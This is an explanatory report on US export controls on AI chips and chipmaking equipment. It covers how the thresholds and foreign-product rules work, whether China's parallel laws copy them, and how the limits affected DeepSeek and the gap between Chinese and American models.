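# Export controls on AI chips: their effect on Chinese AI and whether China and other states copy them

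## How chip export controls work and what counts as copying them

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. States have long controlled weapons and nuclear equipment this way. In October 2022 the United States extended the method to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes their practical aim as limiting the computing power, or compute, that companies based in China can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military.

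Over the same years, China has expanded its own export control system, run by its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), and parts of it look much like the American one. The similarity doesn't by itself establish that Beijing copied those parts, because two governments with the same problem can write similar laws independently.

### Why a government can control AI chips at all

Oil is close to impossible to withhold from a determined buyer because its market is diversified enough to have no single point of control, as the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponized Interdependence*. AI chips are nearly the opposite, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the H100, a processor with 80 billion transistors, in California but owns no chip factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it on a process called 4N (both specifications are from *H100*, a hardware page by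 Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university computing service). Outside China, only Samsung and Intel come near TSMC in making chips this fine.

The stages that come before the factory are just as concentrated in a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest patterns, and makes their light source in San Diego. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron supply much of the remaining equipment. Chip designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and the American-based design division of Siemens. The H100 also has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory outside China, and the two Korean firms use American equipment to make it.

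Farrell and Newman argue that global markets tend to produce this kind of concentration. Companies looking for efficiency send more and more business to the largest supplier, because it has the lowest costs or has learned the most by doing. This creates a few hubs that outsiders find hard to replace. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an adversary off, which they call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. To do either, the government also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. When the hubs lie in several countries, those governments have to act together, which is why Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

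The evidence for the theory comes from banking and the internet, with only a passing mention of supply chains. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, grew from 22 countries in 1977 to more than 200 by 2016, and the United States and Europe could together shut a country's banks out of it. On the internet, Washington collected information on a huge scale but did not cut other states off, partly because it lacked the legal means and partly because several administrations thought an open network served American interests better. Control of a chokepoint therefore gives a government the ability to cut others off, but anyone applying the theory to chips also has to explain why a government decides to do so.

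### One chip through the American system

Suppose an American distributor wants to send a crate of H100s from California to a cloud company in Shanghai. The crate is subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, because they apply to all goods in the United States. That alone doesn't mean the distributor needs a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes goods that are "subject to" the regulations from the much smaller group that need a licence.

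The distributor begins with the Commerce Control List, where AI chips have an entry numbered 3A090. The entry turns on total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length cancels that difference. If the results still differ, the highest one counts.

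NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but an asterisk marks this as the rate with "sparsity", a feature that skips zeros arranged in a regular pattern and, according to NVIDIA's account of the chip's design, doubles the standard rate. The standard, or dense, rate is about 1,979 trillion. It already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,830. (The 16-bit rate of about 989 trillion gives the same result.) The sparse rate would give about 31,660, but BIS uses the dense rate. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the NVIDIA H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP under 21,000, and the H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, according to the hardware notes of the supercomputing specialist Glenn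 Lockwood. Only the dense figure is below that limit. Since 2023 the entry has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

Whether a listed AI chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. Exporters need one for China, which belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have again needed a licence for two wider country groups, and for the first time for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be sent on to China. American-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

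An exporter may need a licence because of who the buyer is or how the items will be used, even when the destination alone would not require one. Exports to a data centre in Ireland, for instance, need a licence if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. That test has applied since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, and BIS (2026) reminded exporters of it in guidance issued in May. As an example of a restriction based on use, BIS restricts many items if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer, which includes being aware of a high probability that they will. The November 2026 rule added use in a data centre anywhere that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H100s at 15,830 TPP each.

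The Shanghai order needs a licence on the first two grounds, and none of the standing exceptions covers a data-centre chip this powerful. The distributor therefore applies to BIS, which decides together with other departments under a published review standard. The standard may be a presumption of denial, which means the application will be refused unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, or case-by-case review, which has no default outcome. Before January 2026 an H100 for China faced a presumption of denial. It now qualifies for case-by-case review because its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, 3,350 gigabytes per second, is below the rule's limit of 6,500. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American orders, that total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that an independent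 laboratory in the United States has tested the goods. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

The easier standard covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if the same chips ship directly from Taiwan, or if a Shanghai company orders them for a subsidiary in Ireland.

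Licensing also tells BIS who uses which chips. Applicants must submit shipment numbers, technical specifications and a list of remote users based in China, Russia and six other places. This is a modest example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

### Reaching foreign factories and named companies

The crate in California was an easy case because it started in the United States. Most AI chips start abroad, so BIS uses two legal mechanisms to control them.

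The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A designer in Seoul might use no American software, have its AI chip made in Taiwan, and sell it to a customer in Shenzhen. The chip never enters the United States, but the Korean company needs a licence from Washington because the factory etches its wafers with machines built from American technology. BIS's *Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate product of a technology or of software. The rule also covers the output of any plant that is itself a direct product of American technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is one. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component. Hardly any advanced factory can do without American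 machines in that sense. If the Korean company sold the chip to a French university instead, the American regulations would still apply, because the version of the rule for advanced computing has a worldwide scope, but the destination would not trigger a licence requirement.

BIS's 2024 table lists ten of these rules, each with its own combination of technology, product and destination. In December of that year, BIS added more for chipmaking equipment. For some companies on the American blacklist, the entry in the product column is "any item".

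The de minimis rule extends American controls to a foreign-made product when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. Suppose a German firm sells a measuring instrument for €100,000 that contains €20,000 worth of American parts, and those parts would need a licence for either China or Iran. Because they make up 20% of the instrument's value, American controls apply if it is sold to Iran but not if it is sold to China. Some goods have no minimum threshold. Certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China are controlled if they contain even one American chip, unless the exporting country qualifies for an exclusion.

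The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Suppose an American wholesaler sells ordinary laptop processors to a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, and any other shop in the same city can buy them without a licence. If BIS adds the camera maker to the list, the wholesaler needs a licence to sell it those processors, and usually any other item subject to the regulations. A listed company can try to avoid this by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, under the Affiliates Rule. Two months later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the extension for a year.

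### The Chinese counterparts

China's general export control system is recent. From the 1990s onward, China controlled exports of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods through separate regulations that largely followed international non-proliferation lists.

| Chinese instrument | Date | Nearest American instrument | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law | passed October 2020, in force that December | Export Control Reform Act | August 2018 |
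| Regulations on dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) | in force December 2024 | Export Administration Regulations | rewritten in March 1996 |
| Catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export | 2001, with several revisions since | technology entries on the Commerce Control List | older than the catalogue |
| Unreliable entity list | announced May 2019, rules September 2020 | Entity List | 1997 |

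China's Export Control Law gives the government the usual tools: a list of controlled items, licences, and checks on end users and end uses. One article, which has no close American equivalent, allows China to retaliate with reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to the detriment of Chinese security and interests. The 2024 regulations merged the older non-proliferation rules and allowed MOFCOM to control goods made abroad that contain specified Chinese items or are made with specified Chinese technology. Beijing used this power for rare earths in October 2025.

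The catalogue, which predates the contest over chips, covers know-how rather than goods and sorts technologies into those that nobody may export and those that need a licence. The unreliable entity list targets foreign companies that harm China's security or stop supplying Chinese firms for non-commercial reasons, and its penalties include bans on trade with China and on investment there. Its name resembles that of the American Entity List, but the closer equivalent is the "control list" of foreign importers and end users under the Export Control Law, to which MOFCOM added 28 American companies in January 2025.

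### Copying and its look-alikes

Convergence is the neutral term for two countries' rules becoming more alike, and it can have several causes. Copying means that a state adopts a legal device because another country has it, and models its version on that country's. Alignment means that a partner state is persuaded or pressured to adopt the same control, as when an ally restricts exports of a chipmaking machine at Washington's request. Retaliation means that a state responds to another state's measure. The response can take any form, including a tariff, an investigation, or an export control that happens to resemble the one that provoked it. In the remaining case, parallel regulation, two states separately adopt similar rules because they face a similar problem.

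These can overlap. A government may retaliate with a borrowed device, and then the motive is retaliation and the form is a copy.

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments policy diffusion. In a 2008 article, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tracked anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found four mechanisms: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and gave way to coercion by state governments. Learning and imitation are both forms of copying, while coercion is the most forceful form of alignment. A sample of 675 cities is large enough to separate these mechanisms statistically. Export controls on AI involve only two large states and a handful of partners, so the evidence has to come from texts, dates and documents, and it often won't support a firm conclusion.

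The best evidence of copying is unusual wording or structure that appears in both countries' rules. Every export control system lists controlled goods and requires licences, so finding both features in Chinese law is not evidence of copying. A foreign statute that measured chips by total processing performance (TPP) and set its threshold at 4,800 would be strong evidence, because nobody would arrive at that number independently. Rules can also be similar because they draw on the same source. Chinese and American rules on missile parts are alike partly because both follow international lists, and neither country copied them from the other.

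The order in which states adopt controls is mainly useful for ruling out copying, since a state cannot copy a rule that does not yet exist. Adopting a control after the United States did is weak evidence of copying, because the United States has been regulating exports for longer than almost any other country. The length of the gap is more informative, since a measure that follows a foreign one within days or weeks is probably retaliation. Another sign of retaliation, visible only later, is that the state drops its measure when the other side drops the original. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the exploitation of a network position by the bargaining advantage it brings. A government will trade away a measure it adopted for bargaining, but it has less reason to trade away one it adopted to keep a technology at home.

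Drafters' own writing is useful evidence of copying when it is specific, as when a legislative commentary discusses a named foreign provision. General statements are much weaker evidence. MOFCOM often describes its controls as consistent with international practice, but it would have reason to do so whether it had borrowed the rule or invented it. Allied governments, by contrast, are tempted to present controls they adopted under American pressure as their own idea.

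The hardest test is whether the rule would make sense if the foreign model did not exist. Farrell and Newman's theory helps here because it implies that a state with authority over a hub and the institutions to use it may well do so for its own reasons. By that reasoning, China would have grounds to control a material that it dominates even if the United States had never restricted a chip. Farrell and Newman also expect states under pressure to turn network effects back on their adversaries or to make themselves less dependent. They report that the initial American decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. The theory therefore accounts for both parallel regulation and retaliation. It does not predict the copying of legal form, at least not directly, but it leaves room for it, because a government that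 has the hub but lacks the institutions needs a law quickly and a tested foreign one is available.

China's unreliable entity list shows how the tests combine. BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List in mid-May 2019, and Beijing announced its own list about two weeks later. The names are similar, but the criteria and penalties are different, and a list of companies that cut off Chinese customers would have little purpose if no foreign government were ordering them to do so. This suggests that China was retaliating and borrowed little more than the name. MOFCOM took sixteen months to publish the rules and did not name any companies until February 2023, which suggests that the announcement was meant mainly as a warning.

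By contrast, the evidence suggests that China copied the design of its 2024 provision on foreign-made goods from American law. One article covers both foreign products with Chinese content and products made abroad with Chinese technology. American law covers the equivalent two categories through its de minimis and foreign direct product rules, which are decades older, and the pairing is unusual enough to make copying likely. Still, any state that controls an input and sees it leave through third countries has a reason to control it abroad, so the American model probably explains the provision's design better than it explains why Beijing wanted one.

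## The 2022 and 2023 chip limits and their effect on Chinese AI models

The TPP threshold that applies to the H100 today dates from October 2023. BIS's October 2022 rule used a different test, and Nvidia had a chip that complied with it within about a month. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models startled investors in January 2025, trained on chips of that kind. Any account of how the controls affected Chinese AI therefore has to distinguish between the two rules.

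### The October 2022 limits and the chips that passed them

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for AI chips bound for China, but only if they met both of two thresholds. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800 on a forerunner of the TPP measure. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. This rate counted both directions but excluded traffic with the chip's own memory. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

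Interconnect speed matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips, which each do part of the work and swap results at every step. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow links should therefore have been useful for ordinary work and poor for training.

Nvidia's main data-centre chip of the time, the A100, narrowly met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. The limits covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two figures, and it chose link speed. The A800, announced in November 2022, is an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers,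 reports that Nvidia reduced the chip's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply. The rule adds up all of a chip's connections, but the H800's ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds only 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 528. For the number formats that AI uses, the H800 calculates as fast as the H100.

BIS later defended putting the 2022 rule into force immediately, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. But Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 AI chips for about a year, twice as long as that delay.

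### The October 2023 rule and the H20

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect speed test after BIS learned that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around interconnect speed. Under the new rule, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, which caught the A800 (4,992) and the H800 (about 15,830).

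BIS also fixed an ambiguity in how it scores chips. The 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest input or output of an operation, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits could arguably get double the score. Commenters complained that the score could be calculated in several ways. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

Buyers can get around a limit on each chip's computing power by buying a larger number of weaker chips. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. A small chip with a lot of computing power for its size can now need a licence even if its TPP is well below 4,800.

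Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied with all of these limits. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9.

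| Test in the October 2023 rule | H20 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | No |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, with density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, density too low |

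If the H20 had performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148 trillion, its TPP would have been exactly 2,400 and the third test would have covered it. Exporters could still ship data-centre chips covered only by the last two tests to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. Because the H20 stayed below the threshold, Nvidia did not have to give notice. Two smaller chips released with the H20 fell below other thresholds. The L20 has a density of 3.13, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

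In October 2023, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia could not get round the new rule even with an entirely new design. By 9 November, its writers had changed their minds. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) expressed surprise that Nvidia had found a way, and estimated that one of its new chips for China was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

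The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster, delivering 4.0 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a model generates text, because the model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each new token (a word or part of a word) and does relatively little arithmetic with them. The H20's links to other chips also returned to 900 gigabytes per second, because the 2023 rule dropped the limit on link speed. The 2023 limits therefore hindered training much more than serving users, at least until the US government restricted the H20 itself in 2025.

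### DeepSeek-V3, a product of the first rule

DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, or 54 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the full training would have cost $5.576 million.

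This figure covers only the final training run, though much of the press took it for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also assumes a rental price for the chips, so it doesn't show what the company paid for them. The omitted costs could be large. For 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, of which the final training runs of released models were a small part.

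V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks, called experts, of which only a few work on any given token. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move constantly between them, which is slow on H800s. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four machines and scheduled the work so that a chip calculates on one batch of data while it sends another. They reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for moving data, and they avoided a common way of splitting single layers across chips because it needs fast links.

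These adaptations to the export control took up 20 of the chip's 132 units, or 15%. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most of that tenfold difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Google researchers had built very large models this way by 2021, before the United States had any controls on AI chips, so this larger reduction in computation did not originate as a response to them.

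V3's training cost was also about what one would predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard training-cost formulas to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. Its dollar estimate is half the reported one because it assumes cheaper computing. The paper concludes that V3's architecture follows the known scaling laws. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, made a similar argument in January 2025. He wrote that V3 was near the level of American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was in line with the normal decline in costs. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls at the time, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

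DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence that the 2022 limits failed, because the H800 was nearly as useful as the H100 to engineers prepared to work around its slower chip-to-chip links. People often cite V3 as proof that the chip limits failed altogether, but it is poor evidence about the 2023 limits, which took effect after such chips had already reached China.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The Chinese outlet TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (2026) traces the company's move from the H800 to Huawei's Ascend chips, which it uses to run V4, and then to a chip of its own. Citing a Reuters report of July 2026, it describes the chip project as a year old, at an early stage, and meant for running models rather than training them. V4.1 Flash followed in October. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that DeepSeek cut its use of high-bandwidth memory to a quarter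 and of storage drives to an eighth. DeepSeek had reason to economise on high-bandwidth memory, which is among the things China finds hardest to obtain. Ferreira also finds the model more prone to making things up than its closed competitors and rates the frontier models as far more capable.

### How a chip shortage reaches a model

In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A chip shortage affects a model in several ways, some better documented than others.

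A chip shortage probably hurts experiments first. Laboratories test an idea in many small runs before risking a large one, and these small runs compete with paying customers for chips. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies put a great deal of computing into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its computing to meet delivery demands. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Chinese executives have a reason to stress the shortage, because they want to buy more chips, but Lin was also publicly doubting his own employer's prospects, which executives are usually reluctant to do.

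Chinese training runs are also smaller. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations (250 billion for each of 14.8 trillion tokens). Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took roughly ten times as many. V3 still did better on most tests, so a smaller run does not necessarily produce a worse model. But when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its researchers wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute, and that they planned to scale up.

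Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts problems, often at great length, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For V3, all the training after the first stage, apart from lengthening its context, took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on V3 and released in January 2025, took about 147,000 chip-hours, and by V3.2 the company's budget for this stage was more than 10% of its pre-training budget. The American company xAI reported in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. It is hard to tell how much of this large difference comes from the controls, because few laboratories anywhere did much reinforcement learning in 2024, and DeepSeek has never given a lack of chips as the reason for its small early runs.

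The last way the limits could affect Chinese AI is by leaving companies with too few chips to serve their users. In February 2025, after R1 suddenly became famous, DeepSeek stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts for almost three weeks because it was short of servers. Tencent's capital spending was about 25% lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its executives blamed the supply of AI chips. Tencent's case is fairly direct evidence of a shortage, because the company had money it could not spend. DeepSeek's is weaker evidence, because American companies run out of servers too. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said in February 2025 that his company was out of chips and would have to stagger the release of GPT-4.5.

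Better hardware also raises the speed at which one user can get answers. Zhao and colleagues work out an upper limit for V3. In each layer, a chip handling 32 tokens sends each of them to 9 experts and gets the results back. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 gigabytes per second ≈ 121 microseconds

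The 50 gigabytes per second is the speed of the network between machines. The engineers double the result, because their schedule alternates two batches, and multiply it by 61 layers. This gives 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 newer chips joined at 900 gigabytes per second. Both figures are upper limits that nobody reaches in practice. The 2023 rule affects speed here by keeping the faster cabinet, which is far above the limits, out of China. The slower network is also standard for clusters of H100s. The difference in speed is considerable for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer.

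### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates from 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months.

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but not all are, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the gap between Chinese and American models.

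The US government's estimate is lower. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, a Korean outlet, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI also judged it the best Chinese model so far, some 200 points above Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

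Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives one of the more optimistic assessments of Chinese models, describing the gap between them and the top American models as closing "almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. However, these scores don't measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. When two models both do well on a test, their scores are bound to be close, and the last few points may take as long to gain as all the earlier ones. Stanford HAI itself warns that models are outpacing the tests and that questions about the tests' reliability are growing.

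Months are a better unit, but the number of months depends on how the gap is measured. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear at intervals and almost never have equal scores. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in April, and American models scored 148 the previous June and 151 the previous August. The gap is eight months counting from the August model and ten counting from the June one. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure between the lines. Epoch AI's figures for open models show how much the choice of method matters. The average gap of four months corresponds to eight points on its index, but the frontier rose by only about 15 points a year from April 2024, and at that rate eight points would take more than six months.

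All these measures have further problems, and the errors don't all run the same way.

Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, makes Chinese laboratories look closer to their American rivals than they are. DeepSeek openly used it between its own models to pass R1's reasoning style on to V3. The contested cases involve American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, the scores of Chinese models partly reflect the American compute used to train the models they learned from. Distillation can help a laboratory catch up, but taking the lead this way is hard because it requires a more advanced model to copy.

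CAISI's comparison also understates the American lead because it covers only publicly released models. American companies sometimes hold back their best models. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that capable at mathematics for several months. A comparison of release dates misses this delay. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, but they have more reason to publish quickly because they have less spare computing power and are still building their reputations.

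DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro, so anyone can download the model and test it on their own chips. Its score therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek has enough chips to offer it to millions of people. Publishing the weights also lets other companies bear part of the cost of serving the model. Chinese laboratories can build on one another's published work, so the country's best model may improve faster than any one laboratory's stock of chips would suggest.

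The gap between the United States and China is much wider in computing power than in model performance. In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a catalogue of about 500 AI supercomputers, compiled from public reports, in which the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. The catalogue covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese operators have had good reason not to disclose theirs since 2022. It also counts machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count as Chinese. In January 2026 Lin guessed that American computing capacity was ten to a hundred times greater than China's. Private AI investment was also much higher in the United States, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion in China according to The Next Web, although these figures leave out Chinese state funds and what large companies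 spend from their own profits.

### Did the limits hold Chinese laboratories back, or make them efficient?

The strongest evidence that the limits held Chinese AI companies back concerns the mechanism, a shortage of chips. Chinese executives name chips as their main constraint, DeepSeek's researchers attribute a specific weakness to a lack of compute, and Tencent could not spend its budget. But there is no comparison with a China that faced no controls. Chinese models were already behind when ChatGPT appeared, weeks after the first rule and too soon for the rule to be the cause. American companies would have had far more capital even without the controls. The controls explain some of the shortage, but these data cannot show how much.

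The rival reading, that scarcity forced Chinese engineers into inventions that closed the gap, is only partly right. V3's communication schedule and its routing of tokens do work around a weakness that Nvidia built into the H800 because of an export control. DeepSeek also compresses what a model keeps in memory during a conversation, using 70 kilobytes per token against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. But a shortage isn't needed to explain that method, because every laboratory pays for memory and chips and gains from using less of both. Scarcity also didn't make Chinese laboratories the most efficient ones. In the same July 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese teams needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, half of that because of weaker architecture and training methods and half because of data.

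DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American company with five times the chips can use them too. An efficiency gain that everyone shares improves all models without changing their ranking. It could still help companies that are behind more if extra compute brought diminishing returns at the frontier, but Lin's complaint about research capacity suggests that it doesn't, at least not yet.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models seems to have changed little. Amodei put DeepSeek's V3, trained on chips from before the 2023 rule, seven to ten months behind. CAISI put V4 Pro, released two and a half years after that rule, eight months behind. The two estimates used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the gap should have grown if the tighter limits were decisive on their own, and shrunk if they were forcing Chinese laboratories to become efficient enough to catch up.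 Most likely, several effects have roughly cancelled out. American laboratories pulled ahead in compute, while Chinese ones improved their methods, learned from American models, and used H20s, stockpiled chips, Huawei's products, and hardware rented or smuggled through third countries.

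## Chipmaking equipment and memory: allied controls and Chinese production

Limits on Nvidia's exports hurt China less when Chinese factories can make more AI chips themselves, so when BIS limited chip exports in October 2022, it also restricted chipmaking machines. American companies needed a licence to supply Chinese plants that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS also barred American citizens and residents from helping those plants, and within days American toolmakers began to withdraw their engineers.

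ASML and Tokyo Electron were under no such restriction, so a Chinese plant that lost its American suppliers could still buy lithography machines from the Netherlands and coating, etching and cleaning machines from Japan. Chinese chip designers could buy memory from South Korea and order processors from Taiwan, unless local law or an American rule on foreign-made goods prevented it.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

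A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows from a simple formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. ASML's immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, their half-pitch is 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33 and k₁ at 0.32, their half-pitch is about 13 nanometres.

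Despite its name, a "7-nanometre" chip has lines with a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. An immersion machine can't print lines that fine in one exposure, but a factory can split the pattern across several exposures. It can also deposit material along the sides of each printed line and then etch the original line away, leaving two lines in its place. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines in 2018.

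This method, multiple patterning, takes more time and needs more deposition and etching. Each layer must also line up with the previous one to within a nanometre or two, which engineers call overlay. A government that wants to stop 7-nanometre production therefore has to restrict accurate immersion machines and other tools as well as EUV.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

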